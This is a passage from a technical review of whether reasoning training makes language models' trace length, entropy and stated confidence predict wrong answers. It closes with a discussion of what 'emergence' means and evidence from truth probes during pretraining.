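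The limit of 4,096 tokens per response may also raise the AUROC of length, because a trace that hits the limit before reaching an answer is very long and probably counts as wrong. This can't explain much of the result, though. In a separate set of runs with twice the limit, length still had an AUROC of 0.728 in OpenThinker2 and 0.693 in Skywork-OR1.

### Supervised fine-tuning is enough

Five of the six reasoning models had SFT on traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and no reinforcement learning of their own. The sixth, Skywork-OR1, had both. So a model can acquire the length signal without reinforcement learning, although its teacher had that training. About 1,000 traces were enough for iw-SFT. Its developers say their weighting of the training examples brings SFT closer to reinforcement learning, but OpenThinker2 does slightly better without such weighting.

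Imitation could make trace length predict errors. R1 writes longer traces for questions it gets wrong, an observation that Devic and colleagues credit to Alexandros Dimakis. OpenThinker's developers also use trace length to measure difficulty when they choose training questions. A student model could learn from such data to write long traces for questions that look hard. Length would then predict errors because hard questions produce more errors, even if the student had no information about its own chances on a particular attempt.

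In the lineage from R1-Distill to Skywork-OR1, reinforcement learning raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.715 for length and from 0.698 to 0.726 for verbalised confidence. These gains are useful but much smaller than those from SFT, which raised the AUROC for length by 0.13 in iw-SFT and 0.14 in OpenThinker2.

### Sequence probability was already informative

Devic and colleagues' appendices include a result that matters more for the emergence claim. They computed sequence probability for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as well as for two of its reasoning relatives. These are the average AUROCs over the ten datasets:

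| Signal | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker2-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.595 | 0.728 | 0.693 |
| Number of forking tokens | 0.586 | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| Sequence probability | 0.630 | 0.744 | 0.711 |

An AUROC of 0.630 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.47, a moderate effect, in a model with ordinary instruction tuning and no reasoning training. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.729. Token probabilities therefore provided a confidence signal before reasoning training, which then strengthened it.

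Some of the improvement may come from trace length rather than from how certain the model is of each token. Devic and colleagues measure sequence probability as the plain sum of the log-probabilities, with no correction for length, so it shrinks as a trace gets longer. If right answers took 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 2,000, at 0.3 bits per token in both cases, the scores would be −300 and −600 bits. Sequence probability would then separate the two groups perfectly, even though the model was equally certain of each token in both.

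The results suggest something like this happened. Sequence probability's lead over length fell from 0.035 before reasoning training to 0.016 in OpenThinker2 and 0.018 in Skywork-OR1, so most of its gain could come from length becoming a better predictor. Sharma and Chopra's mean trace entropy divides by the number of tokens, so it doesn't benefit from length in this way, but Devic and colleagues' figures can't show whether reasoning training improved it. The choice between a sum and a mean matters. In *U-Space* (2026), lengthening traces without adding information moved uncertainty estimates in opposite directions, depending on how each estimate combined the tokens.

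### Do hesitant words add anything to length?

For each model and dataset, Devic and colleagues considered only tokens that appeared in at least 20 responses and took the 50 with the highest average entropy as the forking tokens. In the reasoning models, the median rank correlation between the number of forking tokens in a trace and its length was well over 0.8.

A correlation like that is hard to interpret because longer texts contain more of almost every word. For example, counting just "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or" predicted errors nearly as well as trace length did in OpenThinker2 (0.734 against 0.743 with the phrase prompt). But "or" is a common word with no special link to doubt, and the search pattern printed in the paper would also match words ending in "or", such as "for".

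Single words also predicted errors well. In OpenThinker2, the best word for each dataset, often "maybe", had an average AUROC of 0.724. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best of 50 words using the same answers they then scored it on.

A fairer test removes the effect of length first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedging expressions in traces from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. The raw count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. Subtracting the count predicted from trace length lowered this to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611. Althoubi concludes that hedging predicts errors only because it reflects length, but 0.611 is weak evidence that hedging words are denser in wrong answers.

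*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) provides some support for that weaker claim. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong traces had about 0.44 more hedging markers per thousand characters than right ones. The analysis adjusted for trace length, the puzzle and the system solving it, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation. On a second task, the estimated difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out zero. Hesitant words may well add some information beyond trace length, though length probably accounts for most of their predictive power in Devic and colleagues' tests.

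The lists of forking tokens are also some evidence against the idea that reasoning training raises entropy at forks. Only "considering" and "sometimes" appear with the same spelling in the top 50 for both Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Skywork-OR1. Both words had lower average entropy in Skywork-OR1, at 1.24 instead of 2.05 for "considering" and 1.19 instead of 2.10 for "sometimes". This doesn't refute Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, who tracked entropy during training, because the two models write in different styles and use the words in different contexts. But it suggests that the signal could grow because the model reaches more forks, even if it is no more uncertain at each one.

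### Questions of similar difficulty

Hard questions may cause both long traces and errors. To check this, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2 on 10,000 maths questions, sorted into difficulty levels with GPT-4o's help. Traces for correct answers grew longer as difficulty increased. Yet within each level, including the hardest, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

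This only partly controls for difficulty, because questions at the same level can differ a great deal, and a question that is easy for GPT-4o may be hard for OpenThinker2. The experiment had only one trace per question, so it could not measure discrimination between correct and incorrect traces for the same question.

### Removing GRPO's length bias

GRPO itself might create the link between length and errors. In its usual form, it divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens. Leaving out some refinements, answer $y_i$ with advantage $A_i$ contributes

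$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.00116 when the answer has 500 tokens, but only −0.00029 when it has 2,000. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and it reinforces short right answers more per token than long ones. Over many updates, wrong answers could grow longer and right ones shorter without any change in the model's uncertainty.

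Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that removes the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both algorithms on maths problems, rewarding only correctness, and evaluated both models after 192 steps.

| Training | Trace length, AUROC | Verbalised confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.618 |
| GRPO | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.591 | 0.569 |

Trace length became slightly more informative under both algorithms, so the improvement does not require the bias in GRPO. But 0.591 is still not far above chance.

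The improvement is also uneven. Under Dr. GRPO, the score on TriviaQA rose from 0.538 to 0.683, and the score on NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, rose from 0.434 to 0.516. These two datasets account for more than two thirds of the total gain, and the average gain on the other eight was 0.013. On NonambigQA, length only went from worse than chance to about chance, so it is still barely useful as a signal there. If the ten datasets are treated as a random sample, the 95% intervals for the average gain run from just below zero to 0.069 for Dr. GRPO and to 0.055 for GRPO. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, because each algorithm was run only once.

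Verbalised confidence worsened more, and more consistently. Its score fell on all ten datasets under both algorithms, by an average of 0.059 with GRPO and 0.049 with Dr. GRPO. After training, length was the better of the two signals, mainly because verbalised confidence had worsened.

These runs were short and used only maths problems, while most of the test questions were about other subjects. Longer or broader reinforcement learning could have a bigger effect, as the Skywork-OR1 results suggest. But on this evidence, imitating R1 strengthens the link between trace length and errors far more than rewarding correct answers does.

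### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

According to Devic and colleagues, the main finding of *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) is that reasoning models' verbalised confidence is better calibrated than that of equivalent models without reasoning training. Devic and colleagues' own results mostly agree on discrimination, which improved for verbalised confidence in all four larger reasoning models and one of the two smaller ones.

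This seems to conflict with the GRPO experiment and with the low AUROCs that Finlay and colleagues found after correctness-only training. The difference may come from how the models were trained. R1's traces contain passages where it doubts and rechecks its work, and the prompts include instructions to assess confidence from the thinking so far. A student trained on such traces has plenty of relevant text to draw on when it states its confidence. In the 7-billion-parameter GRPO runs, the model had no such examples to imitate, and the reward did not depend on its stated confidence.

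Reinforcement learning improved Skywork-OR1's verbalised confidence, which complicates this explanation. But Skywork-OR1 started from R1-Distill, which had already learned to write R1-style traces, so reinforcement learning may help or harm verbalised confidence depending on the model's earlier training.

### A strong length signal outside reasoning models

Althoubi disputes the claim that reasoning training is what makes length informative. He tested eight models, with eight answers per question, and found length AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500. The average was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, an instruction-tuned model that he classes as having no reasoning training, had the highest value.

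Two of his four non-reasoning models are Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off. They have the same weights as the corresponding reasoning models, so comparing the two modes is a good test of what thinking at length does, but it can't test what reasoning training does because both modes have had that training. Only the two Gemma models are relevant to the claim, and they have had post-training too.

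Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the questions. Length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, and most of Devic and colleagues' results fall within the multiple-choice range. Solutions to maths problems vary more in length than answers to multiple-choice questions, and harder problems need longer solutions. This explains why length can predict errors well on maths even for a model without special reasoning training, but not why it predicts them better for OpenThinker2 than for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same questions in the same format. Reasoning training isn't necessary for length to predict errors, but it can strengthen the relationship.

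Notation can also make outputs longer. *Uncertainty Under the Curve* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an organic chemistry question from GPQA Diamond that the model answered correctly in every run, although its outputs exceeded 6,300 tokens. They were long because of chemical formulas, since even a short formula can take up seven tokens.

### How entropy changes along a trace

Interrupting the model can show when in the trace it is uncertain, which length and mean entropy do not. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) stopped the model every 128 tokens, prompted it for an answer, and measured the average entropy of that answer's tokens. In Qwen3-4B, entropy was high at first and accuracy was below 20%. Then entropy dropped abruptly and accuracy rose above 60%. After reaching the right answer, the model went on to write over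 30% more tokens than it needed. A related technique inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token.

To detect the drop, Xu and colleagues use a standard method for finding change points called CUSUM. From 100 example traces, they estimate how common each entropy value is before the drop ($f_0$) and after it ($f_1$). With $H_i$ as the latest measurement, the running score is

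$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; S_{i-1} + \log\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}\right)$$

and the program stops the model when $S_i$ reaches a threshold. Suppose that a low reading is three times as common after the drop as before it. Each such reading adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, so with a threshold of 3 the program stops after three in a row. A single low reading isn't enough, and contrary readings pull the score back towards zero. Across three models and three benchmarks, the method cut tokens by 11.1% with no reported loss of accuracy.

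Xu and colleagues also use the final score to weight votes among several traces for one problem. With 64 traces from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, this beat a majority vote by 3.33 percentage points, or one problem out of 30. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of model, benchmark and confidence-weighted method, with eight traces per problem, and none was significantly better than a majority vote. He didn't test the change-point score, but a gain of one problem gives little reason to expect that it would do better.

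Low entropy late in a trace can also accompany a consistent mistake. Zhu and colleagues prompt for an answer at every token, add up the resulting entropies, and compare the total with how much the model's answers vary over 64 runs. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the correlation was 0.82 on AIME and 0.60 on GPQA Diamond. Of the 60 GPQA questions on which the answers varied least, the model got four wrong in every run. The total is a fair measure of whether the model will repeat its answer, but a repeated answer can still be wrong.

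Those two studies report on reasoning models, but in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) included models without special reasoning training. They divided each trace into its first quarter, middle half and last quarter, and recorded the average uncertainty in each part. They also fitted a straight line to the uncertainty over the whole trace and recorded its slope and how well it fitted. They then trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from these features. The table compares the classifier's AUROC on GSM8K with that of self-certainty, an earlier measure that gives each trace one number based on how far the token probabilities are from uniform.

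| Model | Self-certainty | Entropy features | All uncertainty features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.717 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.566 | 0.684 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.689 | 0.788 | 0.807 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 1.5B | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.727 |

Entropy features from Llama 3.1's traces predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.717 on GSM8K and 0.811 on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. Judged by self-certainty alone, the model would seem to lack the property that the reasoning models have, as Llama 3.3 did in Sharma and Chopra's study. In the two reasoning models, the entropy features were no better than self-certainty on GSM8K. Reasoning training may therefore make information that was already partly present easier to read from a simple summary of the trace.

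The comparison is limited because self-certainty is not the same as mean entropy, which might have worked better for Llama. The classifier was also trained on marked answers, which self-certainty doesn't need. The models differ in size and family. Each produced only one trace per question, so the features may partly reflect how hard the question was. On ProntoQA, entropy features were close to chance for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

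Across the models, uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces from start to finish and usually fell less as they went on. It changed more linearly in correct traces for Llama 3.1, but in wrong traces for the reasoning models. From the first 300 tokens alone, Grünefeld and colleagues predicted errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of up to 0.801. They describe the Llama models as having had mainly SFT and limited reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results therefore show that trace entropy can predict errors without reasoning training, but not whether it can do so straight after pretraining.

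## Training the same model in three ways

Most of the comparisons so far change several things at once, such as the developer, the training data or the model size. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, removed much of this variation by training three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of maths problems, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with on-policy distillation. They then tested whether token-level confidence helps with decisions before, during and after reasoning.

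For SFT, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. This larger model was also the teacher for on-policy distillation.

The test problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. AMC is an easier contest, and the percentages reported for it imply a set of 40 problems. All three tests measure discrimination, which Li and colleagues call calibration.

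### How the score differs from entropy

The score comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. At each step, it takes the $k$ most probable next tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

Li and colleagues use $k = 20$. A high value means high confidence because when one token has nearly all the probability, the other nineteen must be very unlikely, so their negative log-probabilities are large and dominate the average.

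Entropy weights each logarithm by the token's probability, so unlikely candidates hardly matter. This score weights all $k$ candidates equally. The two measures can therefore disagree about which of two distributions is more certain, as in this example with four candidates and base-2 logarithms:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 5.0 |
| 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 1.00 | 7.1 |

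The first distribution is much more certain by entropy, but the second is more certain by the confidence score, even though the model is split almost evenly between two tokens. Fu and colleagues note that higher confidence typically goes with lower entropy, so such disagreements may be rare in practice. Still, results with this score don't automatically apply to the mean trace entropy that Sharma and Chopra used.

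### Before reasoning: which problems will the model solve?

In the first test, the score comes from the probabilities for the response's first token. Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a majority vote over the model's traces gave the right answer, then measured how well the score ranked solved problems above unsolved ones.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average AUROC |
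|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.618 | 0.729 | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| SFT | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| GRPO | 0.464 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.320 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.486 | 0.734 | 0.644 |

The average gives 30 AIME problems the same weight as 500 from MATH-500, although the small sets are much noisier. For a signal with no information, the standard error of the AUROC is roughly

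$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of solved and unsolved problems. The GRPO model solved about 9 of the 30 problems in each AIME set, which gives a standard error of 0.12, so its two AIME results are compatible with chance. On MATH-500, it solved 416 and missed 84. The standard error there is 0.035, and an AUROC of 0.255 lies seven standard errors below 0.5.

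The GRPO model's AUROC of 0.255 is far enough below 0.5 that confidence at its first token helps predict which MATH-500 problems it will solve, but higher confidence goes with failure. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. Using the score as intended would send the wrong problems for extra work.

A standardised first token could produce this result only if its probabilities still varied between problems. A model trained with GRPO may open almost every solution with the same word, but if its first-token probabilities were identical for every problem, all the scores would tie and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A reversal requires the model to be less confident on the problems it usually solves. This could happen if, for example, it always opened hard problems with "To", but opened easy ones with "To", "First" or the calculation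 itself. The score's equal weighting could magnify such small differences, because the nineteen unlikely candidates determine nearly all of its value.

Li and colleagues instead interpret the low AUROC as a weaker ability to assess difficulty. They don't analyse which words open the traces, so a habit of phrasing seems to me at least as plausible an explanation for the low AUROC as a loss of information.

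 Supplying the same opening words for every problem, and measuring the score just after them, would help to separate the two explanations.

### During reasoning: stopping doubtful traces

In the second test, a program averages the score over a sliding window about a tenth as long as a typical trace for the problem. It stops a trace when this average falls below a threshold. The program sets the threshold for each problem from 32 preliminary traces. A higher threshold stops more traces and saves more tokens. The table compares accuracy at the full token budget with accuracy at 30% of it.

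| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.8% → 26.9% | 15.1% → 23.7% |
| GRPO | 21.6% → 22.9% | 18.8% → 21.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 20.8% → 26.5% | 18.5% → 23.5% |

These figures appear to be the average accuracy of the surviving traces, since a majority vote does much better. The SFT model gained the most on both AIME sets, but on MATH-500 the distilled model gained more, rising from 72.6% to 79.2% while the SFT model rose from 68.5% to 73.2%. The GRPO model did better with milder stopping, reaching 25.1% on AIME 2024 at half the budget.

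### After reasoning: choosing among finished traces

The third test bears most directly on the emergence claim. For each problem, Li and colleagues ranked 256 finished traces by average score, kept the top 10% and took a vote among those. This tests whether the scores separate correct from incorrect traces on the same problem, whereas the test before reasoning compares different problems.

| Training | Vote among all traces | Vote among the top 10% | Most confident trace |
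|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

Filtering helped only the GRPO model. This is the closest so far to controlled evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens discrimination, and it is compatible with the overconfidence that such training often causes. The size of the gain is uncertain because about half of the average improvement comes from AIME 2025, where 11.4 percentage points amount to three or four problems. The gain on MATH-500 is smaller, at 3.5 points, but amounts to about 17 problems.

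The losses after SFT and distillation don't show that confidence was useless in those models. Filtering discards nine votes in ten, so a signal has to be good enough to make up for the lost votes. A better baseline for discrimination is the accuracy of an average trace, for which the full-budget figures from the second test can serve. These are the averages over the two AIME sets:

| Training | Average trace | Most confident trace | Vote among the top 10% | Vote among all traces |
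|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| GRPO | 20.2% | 30.7% | 38.7% | 29.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 19.6% | 25.7% | 24.7% | 30.0% |

In all three models, the most confident trace was right more often than the average one. The same holds on MATH-500, where the most confident trace was right 78.4% of the time for SFT, against an average of 68.5%, and 81.4% for distillation, against 72.6%. Part of the difference may come from traces without a readable answer, which lower the average but may be left out of the selection. Even so, all three models probably had some within-problem discrimination, and the GRPO model had the most.

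In the distilled model, a vote among the most confident 10% of traces did no better than the single most confident trace. Those traces may mostly give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Voting corrects errors only when wrong answers differ from one another, and Althoubi found that they differ less often when a model reasons at length. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with thinking mode on and 38% with it off.

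### Where in the trace confidence is informative

Li and colleagues also plotted average confidence along right and wrong traces. After SFT, right traces had higher confidence almost throughout. After GRPO, the two curves were nearly identical at first and separated once the model had committed to an approach. After distillation, confidence was higher in right traces at the start but higher in wrong traces by the end.

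An average over the whole trace can hide a pattern like the last one. Suppose that right traces score 15 over their first 60% and 16 over the rest, while wrong traces score 14 and then 17.5. Both average 15.4, so the average can't tell them apart. If the wrong traces instead score 19 over the last 40%, their average rises to 16.0 and they rank above the right traces, although the first 60% alone would have ranked them correctly.

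The researchers therefore tried averaging confidence over only the informative part of each trace, a method they call PosConf. For the GRPO model, they used the last 40% of each trace and kept the most confident 5% of traces, which raised accuracy to 63.5%, 6.1 points above the full vote. For the distilled model, using the first 60% of each trace raised accuracy for the top 10% from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the full vote's 58.5%. They chose these ranges from the AIME 2024 curves, and AIME 2024 is also one of the test sets, but this overlap doesn't explain the GRPO gain, which is 6.9 points on the other three sets.

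The reversal after distillation is harder to reconcile with the finding that this model's most confident traces do better than its average ones. Differences between problems could explain the conflict, because the curves appear to pool traces from a whole benchmark. For example, an easy problem might have 90 right traces that score 14 and 10 wrong ones that score 13, while a hard problem has 10 right traces that score 18 and 90 wrong ones that score 17. Right traces score higher on each problem, but when the two problems are pooled, right traces average 14.4 and wrong ones average 16.6.

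Other work supports the point that position matters. Grünefeld and colleagues found that in a Qwen2.5 model without special reasoning training, the uncertainty of right and wrong traces fell similarly on GSM8K but diverged clearly in certain sections. A signal can also reverse with no change in training. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the answer predicted correctness with thinking mode off and error with it on.

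However, relative position mixes the effect of position with that of length, because the 60% mark falls at token 1,200 in a short trace and perhaps token 12,000 in a long one. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) separates the two by aligning traces at their ends and using windows of fixed size.

### Why SFT can help trace length but not average confidence

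SFT alone made trace length a better predictor of errors in Devic and colleagues' models, but here it left average confidence a poor filter. These are different signals, since average confidence doesn't take length into account. Devic and colleagues also took one answer per question, so question difficulty could contribute to their result, while filtering compares answers to the same problem.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because length also varies with correctness within a problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 maths problems from two models distilled from R1, and left out problems that a model always or never solved. Wrong answers were longer than right ones to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 in the 7-billion one, a difference that an average score doesn't capture.

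Length may also explain why early stopping worked well after SFT. A longer trace has more chances for its confidence to fall below the threshold. If each separate window had a 5% chance of doing so regardless of correctness, a trace of 10 windows would have a 60% chance of finishing, and one of 20 windows only 36%. When wrong traces are longer, the program removes a larger share of them, even if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Li and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect of confidence.

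SFT also doesn't always make confidence a poor filter. Fu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from R1, sampling 512 traces per problem. Keeping the top 10% by confidence over the last 2,048 tokens raised accuracy from 82.3% to 87.4% on AIME 2025, and from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, another contest. In Li and colleagues' SFT model, filtering by confidence at the end of the trace still lowered accuracy, from 59.8% with the full vote to 54.5%. The starting model, the teacher or the amount of training could explain the difference.

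### Limits of the comparison

Li and colleagues studied only one 7-billion-parameter model, and only in mathematics. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show what its confidence was like straight after pretraining.

The three methods differ in more than their objectives. Only SFT and distillation used a stronger teacher. SFT kept only the teacher's correct solutions, which removed any problem the teacher never solved, so the SFT model may have trained on an easier mix of problems. The GRPO run included a small entropy bonus and a small penalty for moving away from the original model, both of which can limit the entropy collapse seen in other runs.

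Results from one distillation recipe may not hold for others either. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the choice of distillation loss affects how confident the student becomes. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that on-policy distillation worsens overconfidence, which is a claim about calibration, not discrimination.

Li and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times with new samples, which shows how much each trained model's answers vary. But they don't report training any version more than once, so their results don't show whether a second GRPO run would produce the same late separation between right and wrong traces, or whether a second distilled model would reverse in the same way.

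## What emergence means here, and whether the signal was already present

Li and colleagues compared three training methods and found that keeping just the most confident traces helped only the GRPO model, even though its training had not rewarded it for ranking its traces. Whether this is emergence depends on the definition, and researchers use the word for at least four different claims.

### Four claims in one word

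In its weakest sense, "emergent" means that nobody trained for the property directly. Nakkiran and colleagues use the word this way for calibration in base models. They define it in a footnote as a regularity that arises "for free" from a system's dynamics, and they explicitly exclude the meaning based on model size.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

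Many researchers also expect the ability to appear abruptly. This is a separate claim, because an ability can be missing in small models and still grow gradually as models get larger.

The word "emergent" can suggest that the model has gained new information. If a model starts to hedge on its wrong answers after training, it may have gained information about which answers are wrong, or it may have already had that information and only begun to express it.

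The calibration papers don't make all of these claims. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that the models had no explicit calibration objective, and they found good calibration even in very small base models. Sharma and Chopra also claim that calibration is absent before advanced post-training and present afterwards. This resembles Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, with training stage in place of model size. Sharma and Chopra tested no intermediate checkpoints, so they have no evidence that the change was abrupt. They also didn't examine the models' internal states, so they can't tell whether post-training added the information or only led the models to express it.

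Even the weakest claim needs some care, because training can favour a confidence signal without explicitly targeting one. Pretraining indirectly favours calibration because miscalibration adds avoidable loss. GRPO may favour discrimination in a similar way. It raises the probabilities of tokens in correct traces, and if that increase carries over to new problems, correct traces will tend to have higher token probabilities there too. It would therefore not be very surprising to find a confidence signal in either case.

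### A stricter definition

Nakkiran and colleagues take their definition of emergence from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), but the original definition is considerably more demanding. Under it, a system has an emergent property when a much simpler description is enough to predict the system's behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking each molecule.

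Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence: a new organisation that comes with scale, a rapid transition, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and generalisation to different tasks. They expect at least some of these to hold, so a sudden change isn't necessary. Nakkiran and colleagues say they mean the third condition, emergence through compression.

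Behaviour alone isn't enough evidence of emergence under this definition, especially for a language model. Training adjusts every parameter individually, so it may build an impressive ability into the network piece by piece from the data. Calibration measurements only capture behaviour, so they can't establish emergence. Nakkiran and colleagues' adapter test is stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers. But it doesn't show that the model already contains a compact representation of its confidence and uses it when it writes.

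### Can the metric create the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with the same independent probability $p$, and the answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Accuracy is then $p^{10}$.

| Probability of each token being right | Accuracy on whole answers |
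|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.3% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 5.6% |
| 0.85 | 19.7% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

The probability in the left column rises in equal steps, but accuracy stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.25% would get every question wrong about 60% of the time, so it would probably seem to lack the ability.

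*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes how Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with token edit distance, which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. Much of the apparent jump turned into steady improvement. Using more test questions, the team also found that the smaller models were already above chance.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced, pointing out that 2724 is only one edit away from 9724, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487, but is wrong by 7,000. Partial credit based on edit distance may measure how similar the digits are rather than how well the model adds. They also object that some of the smooth curves are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look modest.

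Other replies in the same survey do not have the problem of edit distance. Du and colleagues (2024) found that jumps on two multiple-choice benchmarks persisted under the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, both of which change continuously. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how many facts a model learned that were visible even in the validation loss. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

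Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They trained many copies of the same small models with different random seeds and found that the results fell into two clusters, failures and successes. In a simplified example, failed runs score 10% and successful ones 80%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 50% to 80% as models grow. The average score rises steadily, from 24% to 45% to 66%, but a researcher who trains one model of each size might see 10%, 10% and 80%. The jump is real, but the model size at which it occurs is partly luck. According to Berti and colleagues, the two clusters remained under a continuous score, so the metric didn't create them.

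So Schaeffer's argument explains why a metric can make gradual progress look sudden, but it doesn't show that all sudden progress is an illusion.

### From model size to training stage

The same problem arises when researchers decide whether a confidence signal is present or absent. Sharma and Chopra based their conclusion about Llama on a significance test, which turns a gradual quantity into a yes or no. With their sample, a true Cohen's d of 0.1 would reach significance about 10% of the time, and a d of 0.5 about 88% of the time. A signal that strengthened gradually during post-training could therefore easily seem to have appeared suddenly.

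Neither Devic and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report repeated training runs, so random seeds matter here too. If the effect on confidence also fell into "success" and "failure" clusters depending on the seed, comparing a model before and after a single training run could misrepresent the method's usual effect. Nobody has shown such clusters for confidence, but the comparisons so far couldn't have detected them.

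Other parts of the debate apply less well to post-training. Researchers can order models by size and test whether results from the smaller ones predict results from the larger ones. They can't extend a curve in the same way from SFT to DPO to RLVR, because these stages have different objectives and often different data. A change between two stages needn't be a phase transition, because the developer deliberately changed the training at that point. A claim that calibration changed abruptly is meaningful only within a stage, and testing it requires several checkpoints from that stage.

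### Truth probes during pretraining

When a signal seems to appear after post-training, the information may already have been inside the model. Researchers often check this with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from the model's internal activations without changing the model.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. A typical pair was "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They tested OLMo-3, a family of open models with public checkpoints from different points in training. Each probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activations, trained with up to a million labels. They measured error as 1 minus AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and lower is better.

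| Checkpoint | Probe error, 7B | Probe error, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.286 (10,000 steps) | 0.177 (15,000 steps) |
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

In the smaller model, about 92% of the total improvement in the table came before post-training began. The further drop from 0.111 to 0.096 had occurred by the end of SFT. The preference-tuned and final versions were within 0.002 of the SFT version, so the later stages added almost nothing.

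Post-training made more difference when the probe had fewer labels. With 1,000 labels, the probe's error on the 7B model fell from 0.21 before post-training to between 0.14 and 0.16 after it. The base model seems to contain most of the information that a probe can find with a million labels, and post-training makes that information easier to find with a thousand. We would expect this if post-training mainly exposes information already present.

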